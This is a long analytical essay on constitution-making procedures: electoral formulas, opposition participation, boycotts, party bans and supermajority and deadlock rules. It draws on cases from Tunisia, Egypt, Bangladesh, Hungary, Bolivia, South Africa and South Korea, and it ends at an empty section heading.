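Tunisia elected its constituent assembly on 23 October 2011, nine months after an uprising drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Voters in 33 districts chose among party and independent lists to fill 217 seats. Ennahda, an Islamist party that Ben Ali had banned, won about 37 percent of the votes and 89 seats, or 41 percent. It was by far the largest party but still needed partners to govern and to adopt a constitution.

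The result depended heavily on the type of proportional formula. Tunisia used a quota with largest remainders. In a hypothetical district with eight seats and 100,000 votes, the largest list has 37,000 votes, five others have 9,000, 8,000, 7,000, 6,000 and 5,000, and many tiny lists share the rest. Dividing the votes by the seats gives a quota of 12,500. The largest list wins two seats for its two full quotas and has 12,000 votes left over. No other list reaches a quota, so the remaining six seats go to the six largest remainders. The largest list and the other five each get one of these seats, which gives the largest list three of the eight seats in total.

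The D'Hondt method, which many European countries use, is also proportional. It divides each list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and awards the seats to the eight highest results. With the same votes, the largest list would win five of the eight seats. John Carey, an American political scientist, recalculated the 2011 election with this method and found that Ennahda would have won about 150 seats, or 69 percent. It could then have adopted a constitution without anyone else's votes. So a standard that requires only proportional representation would allow a difference almost as large as the one in Venezuela.

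In Tunisia, a transitional commission with members from parties and civic groups set the rules for electing the assembly before anyone knew exactly how popular each party was. Venezuela's government proposed its rules after it had won a presidential election.

Proportional elections can also delay or obstruct the making of a constitution. Tunisia's assembly was supposed to finish within a year and took more than two. In Czechoslovakia in 1990, Václav Havel insisted on proportional elections so that his former Communist enemies would have a place in the assembly. Elster judges that this decision had serious consequences for him, because Communist deputies, especially those from Slovakia, used their seats to obstruct the constitution. Still, a group that can block a draft in the assembly might also have opposed it if excluded.

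### Reserved seats, gender parity and independents

A proportional formula helps groups that form parties and have enough voters in one place. It does less for small or scattered peoples, and nothing directly for women. Venezuela's three indigenous seats were about 2 percent of the assembly, close to the indigenous share of the population. The Organization of American States' *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* (2000) describes how the members were selected. The process began with more than 1,000 community assemblies and ended with 580 delegates, who approved three names that an earlier congress had put forward. Delegates from the east objected that some peoples had not been represented at that congress. With three seats for 34 communities, most could not have a member of their own.

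Reserved seats gave indigenous Venezuelans representation they would probably not have won in the open contest. But all three members who held these seats supported Chávez, so the seats did not make the assembly more politically balanced. An assessor would have to consider indigenous representation and political balance separately.

Rules about candidates can fail if nobody enforces them or if they fit badly with the electoral formula. Venezuelan law required at least 30 percent of candidates to be women, but according to the OAS, women made up only 8 percent of the national candidates and 5 percent of the regional ones. Tunisia required every list to alternate men and women, but the electoral formula that protected small parties also weakened this rule. Most lists won a single seat in a district, and men headed most lists, so women won only about a quarter of the seats.

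In 2021, Chile guaranteed near-equal numbers of men and women among the members elected to its constituent assembly. Officials replaced some winning candidates with candidates of the opposite sex who had fewer votes. This helped men more often than women, because women had done so well. Chile also reserved 17 of the 155 seats for indigenous peoples and let independents run together on their own lists.

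Independents can attract voters who distrust every party, as many Chileans did, but whom they represent is less clear once the assembly begins to bargain. A party leader who accepts a compromise can usually bring other members along and campaign for the result, while an independent can promise only one vote. In Venezuela, some candidates were independent in name only, and OAS observers thought they used the label to hide their party ties.

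### Iceland's annulled election

Iceland tried to write a constitution with little involvement from political parties. After its banks collapsed in 2008, a left-wing government promised a new constitution, and in November 2010 a forum of 950 randomly selected citizens discussed what should be in it. Three weeks later, 522 people stood for 25 seats in a constitutional assembly. Members of parliament could not stand. Voters ranked individual candidates in a single nationwide district. Turnout was 36 percent.

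On 25 January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election. It found five faults and considered two of them serious: the ballot papers had consecutive numbers in their barcodes, which could in principle have let someone trace a vote, and the authorities had not appointed the observers that the law required. Voters had also filled in their ballots behind cardboard dividers instead of in closed booths. The court did not find that anyone had tampered with the result.

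Parliament voted by 30 to 21 to appoint the winners to a "constitutional council" with almost the same task rather than hold the election again. Of the 25 winners, 24 accepted. The council approved a draft unanimously in July 2011. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, 67 percent of voters agreed that the draft should form the basis of a new constitution. Parliament did not hold a final vote on the bill before the April 2013 election, which the bill's opponents won, and no later parliament has adopted it.

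The annulment is a real defect. A secret ballot protects people whose employer or relatives might punish them for their vote, and a court should be able to object to the barcodes without showing that anyone used them. Parliament also avoided most of the judgment's practical effect by appointing the same people. Yet the council's members were the people voters had preferred, and a body appointed this way has a better claim to represent the public than one that a president picks.

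The senior OAS official in Venezuela called its election free and transparent, although the electoral council had fined Chávez for campaigning. Under a checklist that covered only polling procedures, Venezuela's election would pass and Iceland's would fail, even though the Venezuelan result gave one movement almost total control. Iceland's faults were also easier to fix, because a second election with proper ballot papers would have removed them.

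The draft failed mainly because of a downstream constraint. Iceland's constitution requires parliament to pass an amendment and a newly elected parliament to pass it again. Elster and colleagues point out that the draft would have ended the extra weight of rural votes, so a majority in parliament had an interest in blocking it. They rely on a chapter by Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who had won the most votes in the annulled election and was angry about the outcome. But the explanation fits Elster's older argument that legislatures should not be central to ratifying constitutions. In 2012, though, Elster had predicted that parliament would find it hard to defy the voters if they approved the draft.

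Institutional interest is probably only part of the explanation. The large parties had no members on the council, and the Independence Party, which came first in the 2013 election, had opposed the process from early on. A council of individuals could agree unanimously partly because it did not include the people whose votes the text would later need.

### What a minimum standard could require

A defensible minimum would start with universal suffrage, a secret ballot, and freedom for every significant party to stand. The main political groups should agree on the electoral rules before the vote, or an independent body should set them. Each group's share of seats should roughly match its share of the vote. Assessors should treat a large seat bonus for the biggest group as a defect, even if the polling was clean.

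The gap between a party's share of seats and its share of votes is easy to calculate. It was 4 percentage points for Ennahda, about 30 for Chávez's alliance, and at least 16 for the winning party in the 2026 election to Bangladesh's planned reform assembly. There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable gap. A small gap is also not enough, because a party with 65 percent of the votes and the same share of seats can outvote everyone else unless the assembly needs a larger majority to act.

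Scholars agree less about the electoral system, whether the assembly should be separate from the legislature, and guaranteed representation for particular groups. Elster recommends proportional elections only tentatively, and his Czechoslovak example counts against them. He advises more firmly that the assembly be separate from the legislature, but Tunisia's assembly also passed ordinary laws and supervised the government while it wrote a constitution that rival parties accepted. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) links stronger liberal democracy to inclusive agreements at the founding, which suggests that the form of the assembly may matter less than whether rival parties have to agree. Reserved seats and parity rules are even harder to include in a universal minimum standard, because countries differ over which groups need guaranteed places and how far election results should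 be adjusted to provide them.

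## What counts as opposition participation

Governments that write a constitution over their opponents' objections can often still say that the opposition participated, because participation can mean at least four things: a chance to stand for election to the drafting body, seats in it, influence on the text, or consent to the result. A process can provide any of these without the next. Chávez's opponents were free to run for Venezuela's constituent assembly in 1999 but won six of its 131 seats. A party with 40 percent of the seats can speak in every committee and still lose every vote. It may also win real changes to the chapter on the courts, for example, but vote against the whole text because of the chapter on the president.

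Some parties have influence without holding seats, since drafters can consult them. A party may also consent to a text it did nothing to shape, because it fears the alternative.

Election rules, seat totals and final votes are usually on the public record. The opposition's influence on the text is harder to establish, because it requires comparing successive drafts and finding out who asked for each change. Influence is probably still the most useful thing to require, because seats alone do not give opponents a say in the content, and requiring every opponent's consent would let the smallest party stop the process.

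### What the Venice Commission asks of a majority

The Venice Commission's *Parameters on the Relationship between the Parliamentary Majority and the Opposition* (2019) is a checklist for judging how a parliament treats its opposition. For everyday politics it recommends that "the minority should have its say, and the majority should have its way." The standard is higher for changes to the rules of democratic competition, which the majority should make only after public consultation and negotiations with the opposition. A government with enough votes to amend the constitution must still hold a genuine debate that includes everyone. The opposition therefore gets a real opportunity to influence the text, but the majority does not need its agreement.

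The checklist only partly suits new constitutions. It defines the opposition as groups of members of parliament who oppose the government, so it offers little to a party that is banned or has no seats. The Commission also explains that it chose a checklist format partly because many of these questions have no established standards.

Hungary's 2011 constitution shows how the Commission applies these ideas. The governing coalition, led by Fidesz, had won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and two thirds of the seats, enough to adopt a constitution alone. Opposition parties at first joined the parliamentary committee preparing the text, but left mainly because parliament had limited the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Three Legal Questions* (2011). Coalition members introduced the draft on 14 March 2011, and parliament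 adopted it five weeks later. The BBC's *Hungary's new constitution 'puts democracy at risk'* reports that the far-right Jobbik party voted against it, while the Socialists and Greens walked out before the vote. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) criticises the lack of transparency, the very tight timetable and the poor dialogue between majority and opposition. It still calls the adoption of a new constitution a commendable step, and does not treat the constitution as invalid because of these faults.

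### When opponents walk out

Hungary's opposition gave up its place on the committee, which makes it harder to claim that the majority excluded it. Under the 2019 checklist, even major political disagreements do not justify an organised mass boycott of parliament. Such a boycott is acceptable only in rare and extreme circumstances, where the majority's actions have put parliament's legitimacy in doubt.

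A boycott does not automatically discredit what the remaining members do. Nearly all of Albania's opposition members of parliament resigned in 2019, and parliament amended the constitution without them the following year. The Venice Commission and ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* expresses regret at the resignations but finds that an incomplete parliament is compatible with international standards if it meets its quorum. A boycott can invalidate a vote, however, if it prevents a quorum. International IDEA's *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026) describes a South Korean bill that would have let the National Assembly approve or lift martial law. The opposition stayed away and attendance fell short of the required 191 members, so the vote did not count.

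### Egypt in 2012

Egypt's boycott is much harder to judge, because the government and its opponents both had reasonable complaints. After protests drove President Hosni Mubarak from office in February 2011, a council of generals took power and issued an interim constitution. Under its Article 60, the elected members of parliament would choose 100 people to write a permanent constitution within six months, and voters would then decide on it in a referendum. The International Commission of Jurists' *Egypt's new Constitution* (2012) points out that the article did not explain how to choose the 100 or whether members of parliament could be among them.

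Islamist parties controlled about 70 percent of parliament. The Muslim Brotherhood's party was the largest, followed by the more conservative Salafis. In March 2012 parliament gave half the assembly's seats to its own members. More than 20 of the people it chose resigned, complaining that women and religious and other minorities were poorly represented. In April an administrative court ended this first assembly, ruling that Article 60 did not allow members of parliament to sit in it.

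The generals then threatened to set the rules themselves. On 7 June the parties agreed to divide the seats of a second assembly equally between Islamists and others, but they disagreed about who was an Islamist. Ottaway (2012), in *Egypt*, reports that the Brotherhood counted only members of its own party and of the main Salafi party, while its opponents also counted smaller religious parties and even al-Azhar, Egypt's leading institution of Islamic learning. When parliament approved the list of members on 12 June, 57 members of parliament walked out. Two days later the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled that the law for electing parliament's lower house was unconstitutional, which led to that house being dissolved and to new lawsuits against the assembly.

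The assembly's rules required members to seek consensus on each article first. If they couldn't reach it, the article needed 67 votes to pass. If it fell short, it needed 57 votes after further changes. Steinbeis (2013) argues in *The New Egyptian Constitution* that the Brotherhood's party got the membership it wanted, so it could be sure the assembly would finish its work despite any disagreements among members.

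Many non-Islamist members nevertheless took part for months. By late November about a third of the assembly had resigned, according to Minority Rights Group's *MRG urges Egypt to give Constitution drafting process more time* (2012). *Constituent Assembly okays draft Egypt charter in night-time session* (Essam El-Din, 2012) names Article 219 of the draft as the main reason secular members and church representatives left. Egypt's previous constitution had made the "principles" of Islamic law the main source of legislation, and the courts had read that word narrowly. Early in the drafting, members had promised to leave the provision alone. They kept its wording, but Article 219 redefined "principles" to include a much larger body of Sunni legal thought.

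On 22 November President Mohamed Morsi, who came from the Brotherhood, barred the courts from dissolving the assembly or reviewing his own decisions, and gave the assembly two more months. The Supreme Constitutional Court still planned to rule on the assembly's future on 2 December, and on 28 November the assembly's leaders announced they would finish the text in a day. Amnesty International's *Egypt’s new constitution limits fundamental freedoms and ignores the rights of women* (2012) says this left no time for real debate.

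Members voted through the night on more than 230 articles. The Las Vegas Sun counted 85 people in the room, including four women (all Islamists) and no Christians. Islamists had taken most of the vacant seats that the assembly filled. When one article drew 16 objections, the chairman pointed out that the rules required a 48-hour delay. He then called another vote, and all but four members dropped their objections.

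*The Egyptian Liberals' Soft Defeat* (Masoud, 2012) describes how opposition leaders considered boycotting the December referendum but eventually urged a no vote. Al-Monitor gives the official result as 63.8 percent in favour on a turnout of 32.9 percent. About 10.7 million people voted yes, or 21 percent of eligible voters.

The constitution lasted about six months before the army removed Morsi and suspended it in July 2013. The new authorities appointed a committee to write the next one, and this time the Brotherhood rejected the process. Democracy Reporting International's *Key Elements of Egypt's 2014 Constitution* concludes that this process was not inclusive either.

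### Exclusion or an attempted veto

The Brotherhood's party thought that winning the election entitled it to dominate the assembly. On that view, the walkouts were an attempted veto by parties that had lost. Its opponents replied that parliamentary majorities change, so an assembly writing a lasting constitution should reflect the whole of society. They presented their departure as evidence that the Islamists had effectively excluded them.

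The veto reading fits the June walkout better than the November one, because the 57 who left in June had not yet seen a draft they could object to. Ottaway notes that the deal on seats began to break down before parliament had published the list of members. She takes this as a strong sign that some parties would have preferred the generals to rewrite the constitution, since that was the surest way to reduce the Islamists' role. These parties also had a reason to delay, because a pending court case might dissolve parliament.

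The November resignations look much more like exclusion. The members who left had worked on the text and had seen the majority get around a promise about its most sensitive provision. Human Rights Watch (2012) reports that they blamed the Islamists' refusal to compromise on key issues, including religion. The majority responded by filling seats with its own supporters and speeding up the work, although it had just received two extra months.

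The evidence from the drafts is more mixed. A Brotherhood member of the assembly said the text reflected six months of debate, including the liberals' contributions before they withdrew. This claim has some support, since the final version dropped a clause that would have made women's equality conditional on Islamic law. But Steinbeis thinks liberals gained almost nothing on women's rights overall, because similar provisions reappeared elsewhere in the text. The army had more success than the liberals. According to Human Rights Watch, the assembly deleted a ban on military trials of civilians after military justice officials objected.

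Assessors can look for the same kinds of evidence in other countries, including whether a party left before the bargaining began or after it had tried and failed to change the text, and whether it named conditions for returning that the majority could have met without giving up its whole programme. A party that expects a better deal from the army or the courts has a reason to make the assembly fail. Successive drafts and committee minutes can show whether the majority accepted any of the opposition's proposals.

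Which parties stayed also matters. In South Africa, the Inkatha Freedom Party left the constitutional assembly in 1995 because the African National Congress had not kept a promise of international mediation. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, stayed and negotiated to the end. The assembly adopted the text in May 1996 by 421 votes to two, with ten abstentions. Inkatha had a real grievance, but its absence was weaker evidence against the process as a whole than the departure of almost every non-Islamist in Egypt.

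Motives for a boycott are often mixed, and an assessor may not need to settle them. It is more practical to ask whether opponents who stayed and bargained in good faith could still have changed the text. If they could, a party should not be able to discredit the process by leaving. In Egypt, opponents probably could have changed the text over the summer, but by the night of the final vote they clearly could not.

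### Bangladesh from 2024 to 2026

In Bangladesh, the party that had just won the election refused to take part. The interim government that followed Sheikh Hasina, led by Muhammad Yunus, set up six expert commissions, including one on the constitution. That commission had nine members, was chaired by the political scientist Ali Riaz, and worked from October 2024 to January 2025. It consulted civic and professional groups and heard from tens of thousands of households through a survey and online submissions. Parties could send written proposals, but direct talks with them came later.

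A second body, the National Consensus Commission, held those talks, with Yunus as chair and Riaz as deputy. It met each party separately, shortened the list of issues, and then discussed the remaining ones with all the parties together. The talks produced the July National Charter of October 2025.

The parties had considerable influence. Many people wanted proportional representation in parliament, but the major parties resisted, so the reformers proposed a proportional second chamber instead. They dropped other ideas that lacked broad support. According to Abebe and colleagues, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) expected to win the election and wanted it held first, with as few constraints as possible on the winner. The commissions put off discussing how to carry out the reforms until the parties had agreed on their content, and the charter does not cover it. This made agreement easier,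 but it left the most difficult question until one party would have much more power than the rest.

After voters approved the charter and gave the BNP a large majority in February 2026, the party refused to join the constitutional reform assembly meant to implement the charter. As of 30 June 2026, International IDEA doubted that the reforms would succeed, partly because it was unclear which were binding.

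The BNP could hardly claim to have been excluded. It had stood for election, won most of the seats and influenced the text, so its refusal was effectively a veto. It had a democratic argument for resisting the second chamber, because it had recorded its objection before voters gave it a majority. But the charter won many more votes than the party did, and the argument does not apply to the many proposals that the BNP had endorsed.

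Bangladesh did exclude Hasina's Awami League. In May 2025 the interim government banned all the party's activities under an anti-terrorism law until a domestic war crimes court had finished trying the party and its leaders over the killings of protesters in 2024. The Election Commission then suspended the party's registration, so it could not run candidates in February 2026. The League was also excluded from the consensus talks. It had won nearly half of the vote in 2008, in the last election that both main parties contested under a neutral caretaker government. The July Charter was therefore an agreement among the League's opponents, and the League could not legally campaign in the referendum that approved it with 68 percent of the vote.

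### Whether a process may exclude parties that reject democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, made the classic case for exclusion in 1937. He argued that fascist parties had used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy, and that democracies should restrict such parties before they became too strong. He called this "militant democracy". The argument is especially strong for a constituent assembly, because a party that controls one can abolish elections or rig their rules, and later voters may be unable to reverse the damage. West Germany adopted the idea after the war, and its Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

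Another argument concerns safety. A party whose leaders have ordered the killing of opponents may be able to intimidate voters and other assembly members. Survivors may reasonably refuse to negotiate with the people responsible.

The main objection is that a party's rivals often decide whether it rejects democracy. On the night of its final vote, Egypt's assembly approved a ten-year ban on political activity for leading figures from Mubarak's old party. A supporter of the ban expected it to affect up to 1,500 people. Essam El-Din reports that al-Azhar's representative objected to punishing people whom no court had found guilty of corruption, but Brotherhood and Salafi members insisted on the ban. Just over a year later, Egypt's new rulers declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation.

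A ban also gives the party's supporters, who remain in the country, less reason to accept a constitution made without them. In February 2025, before Bangladesh banned the Awami League, the UN human rights office advised against party bans that would effectively disenfranchise a large part of the electorate. It gave this advice even though it had estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in the League government's repression of the 2024 protests.

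The Venice Commission's 1999 guidelines on banning political parties fall between these views. They allow a ban only where a party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. Wanting to change the constitution peacefully is not a sufficient reason. A court must decide after a fair hearing, and a party is not responsible for what individual members did without its authorisation. These rules would protect a party that seeks a monarchy or a religious state only through votes. They will not satisfy anyone who shares Loewenstein's worry about parties that win power legally.

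Bangladesh does not belong to the Commission, but the guidelines are still a useful comparison. The violence of 2024 was serious enough to justify asking a court to consider a ban. The government instead banned the party by executive order before any court had ruled on its responsibility. It could have barred only the leaders facing charges and let other members stand, although it is hard to know whether the League would have accepted those terms or whether its candidates could have campaigned safely.

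## Supermajority rules inside the drafting body

Opponents of the largest party can sit in a constituent assembly to the end and still lose every vote. A supermajority rule, which requires a set share of votes above one half, makes it harder for that party to win alone. In an assembly of 150 members, a two-thirds rule requires 100 votes, so any 51 members can block a text.

How well a two-thirds rule protects opponents depends on how votes become seats. Suppose the largest party wins 48 percent of the vote for a 150-seat assembly. A closely proportional formula gives it 72 seats, so it needs the support of 28 members from other parties. A formula that favours large parties might give it 102 seats, or 68 percent, which is enough to ignore every other party. Raising the threshold to three quarters would require 113 votes, but a party with 102 seats might get the other 11 from one small ally.

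The Fidesz coalition in Hungary in 2010 and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party in 2026 each won about half of the vote and at least two thirds of the seats.

### Members who stay away

The number of votes needed also depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those present. If two thirds of all 150 members must vote yes, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If the rule counts only those present, 51 opponents lose their veto by walking out, because 99 members remain and 66 votes are enough. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, limits the problem but often not by much. With a quorum of 76, as few as 51 members could adopt a constitution.

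Tunisia's assembly had an even lower quorum. A sitting could resume after an hour's delay with only a third of the members, according to International IDEA's unofficial translation, *The 2011 Tunisian Constituent Assembly's Rules of Procedure*. This did little harm, because votes to approve the constitution required a majority of all members, present or not.

South Korea also counts all members. On 7 May 2026, its National Assembly voted on a constitutional amendment for the first time in 39 years, according to The Korea Times' *Constitutional revision drive stalls as PPP boycotts Assembly vote* (2026). President Yoon Suk Yeol had briefly imposed martial law in December 2024. Under the bill, which six parties proposed, any such declaration would lapse if parliament rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. The bill needed votes from 191 of the 286 members. Son (2026), in *Constitutional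 amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*, reports that 178 members were present and 106 members of the conservative People Power Party (PPP) were absent. The speaker waited about half an hour for them before declaring the vote invalid.

The PPP had enough seats to block the bill by attending and voting no, which would have taken 96 votes. Staying away also prevented its members from breaking ranks, and the bill's supporters needed only about 13 of them. Most of the party had also stayed away on 7 December 2024, when a first motion to impeach Yoon failed because too few legislators voted. A week later they attended, and a second motion passed with at least 12 PPP votes.

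### Votes on articles and on the whole text

Assemblies usually vote on each article and then on the complete text, and the two votes can have different thresholds. In Tunisia, an article needed an absolute majority of all members, 109 of 217, while the whole draft needed two thirds, or 145. Ennahda and its two coalition partners began with 138 seats, enough to pass every article alone but seven short of adopting the whole draft. A rule like this prevents a minority from blocking individual articles, but it protects opponents only if they are willing to reject an entire constitution over the few articles they cannot accept.

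ConstitutionNet's *The making of a Constitution*, by Sélim Ben Abdesselem, an opposition member of Tunisia's assembly, describes how the opposition rejected the draft of June 2013. They accused Ennahda of using its majority in the coordinating committee to rewrite points that the drafting commissions had already agreed. After Mohamed Brahmi, an opposition member, was assassinated on 25 July, the opposition boycotted the assembly for three months, and the assembly's president suspended work until they came back.

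A "consensus committee" then negotiated the disputed articles, while the main trade union and three other organisations mediated the wider political crisis. The argument over who should appoint senior judges took two days to settle. Ennahda wanted the justice minister to do it, and the opposition wanted a judicial council. They agreed that the president would appoint them, but only on the council's recommendation. On 26 January 2014 the assembly adopted the constitution by 200 votes to 12, with four abstentions, according to the Council of Europe's *Tunisia* (2014).

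The Global Observatory credits the two-thirds rule with forcing members to compromise. Ben Abdesselem partly agrees, but he thinks Ennahda could have found the missing votes among independents. The party was also under pressure to leave government, and it had just watched Egypt's army remove Mohamed Morsi. The rule was probably one of several reasons for the compromise.

Bolivia's assembly spent its first months fighting over which votes needed two thirds. The March 2006 law that convened it required two thirds of the members present to approve "the text" of the new constitution. That July, Evo Morales's Movement for Socialism won 137 of the 255 seats, 33 short of two thirds. In November its delegates adopted rules that kept the two-thirds vote for the final text and let an absolute majority approve individual articles. Opponents thought "the text" included every article and responded with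 hunger strikes and mass rallies. A compromise in February 2007 required an absolute majority for the draft in outline and two thirds of those present for its articles and final version. Articles the assembly could not settle would go to a referendum.

The talks broke down again, largely over whether Sucre should become the full capital. On 24 November 2007, with most of the opposition absent, 136 members approved the outline in a military compound outside the city. Three people died in the surrounding clashes. On 9 December, 164 members met in Oruro and approved the detailed text. It passed only because the rule required two thirds of the members present, rather than two thirds of the full assembly, which would have been 170.

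Congress had to call the ratification referendum, and Morales's opponents still controlled the Senate. In October 2008 they used that control to renegotiate more than 100 of the 411 articles, and Morales agreed to seek only one more term. Voters approved the revised text on 25 January 2009 with about 61 percent. The opposition gained much more from its Senate seats than from the two-thirds rule in the assembly.

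### When the votes fall short

A deadlock rule determines what happens if no text gets enough votes. It can affect the bargaining even if nobody uses it, because each side compares the compromise on offer with what it could expect if no text passes.

South Africa had one of the most elaborate. Its interim constitution, which the parties negotiated in 1993, took effect on 27 April 1994. The preamble called for a final constitution that followed "a solemn pact recorded as Constitutional Principles", of which there were 34. The two houses of the new parliament, sitting together as a Constitutional Assembly of 490 members, had two years to write it. They needed 327 votes, and the African National Congress (ANC) had 312. If the assembly fell short, the South Africa's Constitutional Assembly's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) set out these steps:

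1. If a majority but not two thirds supported a draft, a panel of constitutional experts had 30 days to suggest changes that might win two thirds.
2. If the panel could not agree unanimously, or the assembly did not pass its version, a simple majority could approve a draft.
3. Once the Constitutional Court had certified that draft, it would go to a referendum and need 60 percent of the votes cast.
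4. If voters rejected it, the president would dissolve parliament, and a newly elected assembly would have a year to adopt a constitution with 60 percent of its members.

The ANC had won about 63 percent of the vote in 1994 and held almost 64 percent of the assembly's seats. If it kept that support, it could expect to win the referendum or, failing that, to pass its text in the next assembly without help. The other parties could therefore delay the ANC but probably not stop it. Clauses on the provinces also needed two thirds of the Senate, but the ANC held exactly that share, 60 of the 90 seats, so the rule gave no extra veto to parties that wanted strong provinces.

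The Constitutional Principles gave the smaller parties more lasting protection, because the court had to certify that the text complied with them however the assembly passed it. The assembly did not need the deadlock steps, since it adopted the constitution on 8 May 1996 with only two votes against. The court refused to certify this version in September, partly because it made the bill of rights too easy to amend. The assembly passed a corrected version on 11 October, and the court certified it on 4 December.

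Tunisia's deadlock rule was much shorter. If the draft failed to win two thirds, it would go to a referendum. The Carter Center (2012) noted that the law did not cover what would follow if voters rejected it. Ben Abdesselem thinks this uncertainty helped, since no party could predict the result and Ennahda preferred to settle. But the rule was risky, because a no vote would have left Tunisia without a constitution or an agreed way to write one.

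### Who may change the threshold

A majority that cannot meet a threshold may try to lower it. In 2010, Hungary's constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for preparing a new one. An earlier coalition, which also had more than two thirds of the seats, had added this requirement in the 1990s to reassure its opponents. But two thirds of parliament could amend the constitution, so Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement and then wrote the new constitution alone.

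Changing the rules mid-process can also be harmless. On 29 March 1996, less than six weeks before its final vote, South Africa's assembly amended its deadlock rules. South Africa's Constitutional Assembly (1996) explained that the first aim was to ensure it could still refer the draft to the experts if the vote on 8 May failed. The two-year deadline was about to expire, so there would otherwise have been almost no time for the later steps. The amendment required a two-thirds majority and left the two-thirds threshold unchanged.

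Outgoing majorities sometimes raise a threshold instead. Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, reports that in late 2011 Georgia's parliament increased the majority required for future constitutional amendments from two thirds to three quarters. The ruling party lost the election a year later. Whatever that party's motives were, a party that expects to lose has a reason to make its own constitution harder to change. A sensible minimum is that raising or lowering a threshold should take at least as many votes as the threshold requires. This rule would have stopped Fidesz in 2010 but not the Georgian parliament, which had the required two thirds.

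### The case for a supermajority

Supporters hope that a supermajority rule will make rival parties agree, and that a constitution with wide support will last. Elster and colleagues warn that adopting a constitution without consensus can tear a society apart, citing Spain's fiercely anticlerical constitution of 1931, which they say passed with a 53 percent majority. But a two-thirds rule would not have stopped that constitution. In the final vote that December, 368 of about 470 members voted yes and nobody voted no, because much of the Catholic right had walked out over the articles on religion.

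West Germany's drafters had no supermajority rule in 1949, but they aimed for an 80 percent majority and achieved it, by 53 votes to 12. The Fidesz coalition, which passed Hungary's 2011 constitution with its own two-thirds majority, amended it more than a dozen times before losing power in 2026. International IDEA reports that in June 2026, after a landslide victory for Péter Magyar's TISZA party, parliament amended the constitution again to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. These cases suggest that a constitution's durability depends on who is in the majority at least as much as on the majority's size.

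Supermajority rules mainly protect minorities that are large enough to block a text. Under a two-thirds rule in a 150-seat assembly, that takes 51 members, who are likely to come from a large opposition party or an alliance. A linguistic or religious minority with eight seats cannot block anything unless the majority needs its votes. Agreed principles that a court enforces probably protect such groups better than a high threshold does.

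### Status quo bias and the minority veto

Supermajority rules favour whatever constitution is already in place. *Constituent Assemblies* offers this as a reason why assemblies nearly always adopt new constitutions by simple majority, even though many countries require a larger majority for an amendment. If an amendment fails, the existing constitution continues, but a country with no constitution in force has nothing to fall back on if its assembly cannot agree. Parliaments pass budgets by simple or absolute majority for a similar reason. Bolivia did have a working constitution in 2006, so Elster and colleagues do not find its two-thirds rule surprising.

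A model makes the size of the bias easier to see. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* defines the "core" of a constitution as the provisions that nobody can amend, given the rules and what the people involved want. Suppose we number the 150 members from the one who wants the weakest president to the one who wants the strongest. If the president is now weaker than member 51 wants, members 51 to 150 all want a stronger one and have the 100 votes needed to get it. If the president is stronger than member 100 wants, members 1 to 100 can weaken the office. No change can pass if the president's power is between what members 51 and 100 want. Under an absolute majority of 76 votes, that range shrinks to the gap between what members 75 and 76 want.

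The range is narrow if members 51 and 100 want nearly the same thing, and very wide in a polarised assembly. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* similarly concludes from practical experience that an amendment rule's effects depend less on the rule than on a country's politics. The Gambia's failed replacement bills fit this conclusion.

South Korea's failed vote is a clear example of a minority veto. A party with 37 percent of the seats kept in place a constitution that lets a president declare martial law without parliament's approval. The Asia Business Daily's *Wook Wonsik* (2026) reports that the party's floor leader, Song Eon-seog, promised to block any amendment without bipartisan agreement. The speaker gave up on a second attempt the next day, after the party announced a filibuster.

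Song had reasons that a defender of supermajorities could accept. He said the PPP was open to revising the constitution but objected to a "patchwork" of selected changes and to a referendum on the same day as the local elections of 3 June. The party proposed a special committee to discuss a broader revision later in the year. *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says* (Park, 2026) reports that a new speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, tried again in November and ruled out a consecutive term for the sitting president. *Opposition rejects speaker's proposal to change Constitution* (Son, 2026) reported the same day that the PPP had rejected this proposal too. The local elections were over by then, which suggests that timing had mattered less to the party than it claimed.

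A deadlock rule like South Africa's is the best answer to the problem of vetoes. It lets a minority delay a text and demand changes, while still allowing a large majority to eventually put the text to a referendum. However, a majority confident of winning that vote may stop bargaining and wait.

### Bargains that postpone the dispute

Parties that must agree can also do so by leaving the hardest questions open. In *Making Constitutions in Deeply Divided Societies* (2011), political scientist Hanna Lerner found that drafters in India, Ireland and Israel handled conflicts over religion and national identity with vague or contradictory clauses, or left them to later parliaments. Israel's first parliament, elected as a constituent assembly, decided in 1950 to write the constitution chapter by chapter, and the constitution remains unfinished. Lerner thinks postponement can let a divided society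 begin governing itself democratically without one side imposing its identity on the other. She warns that temporary arrangements can become permanent at the expense of individual rights, as with religious control of marriage in Israel.

Tunisia's assembly settled its argument about Islam by keeping an article from the old constitution, which names Islam as Tunisia's religion but does not make clear whether this commits the state to anything. That ambiguity did little damage, but the assembly also left it to later parliaments to set up a constitutional court, which did much more. Parliament had to elect four of the judges, and each needed 145 votes, again two thirds. It had elected only one by July 2021, when President Kais Saied suspended parliament. There was no constitutional court to rule on whether he could do this, and a year later he replaced the constitution.

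Assemblies also postpone decisions for reasons other than supermajority rules. India's assembly put off a common civil code for all religions even though the Congress party dominated it. Lerner's later work suggests that the voting rule may matter less than what happens before drafting begins. In her chapter in *Constituent Assemblies*, on six countries including Egypt, Tunisia and India, success was closely associated with informal talks between rivals before drafting. Six cases cannot show whether the talks produced the agreement or whether parties that were ready to agree were more willing to talk.

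### What the Venice Commission leaves to states

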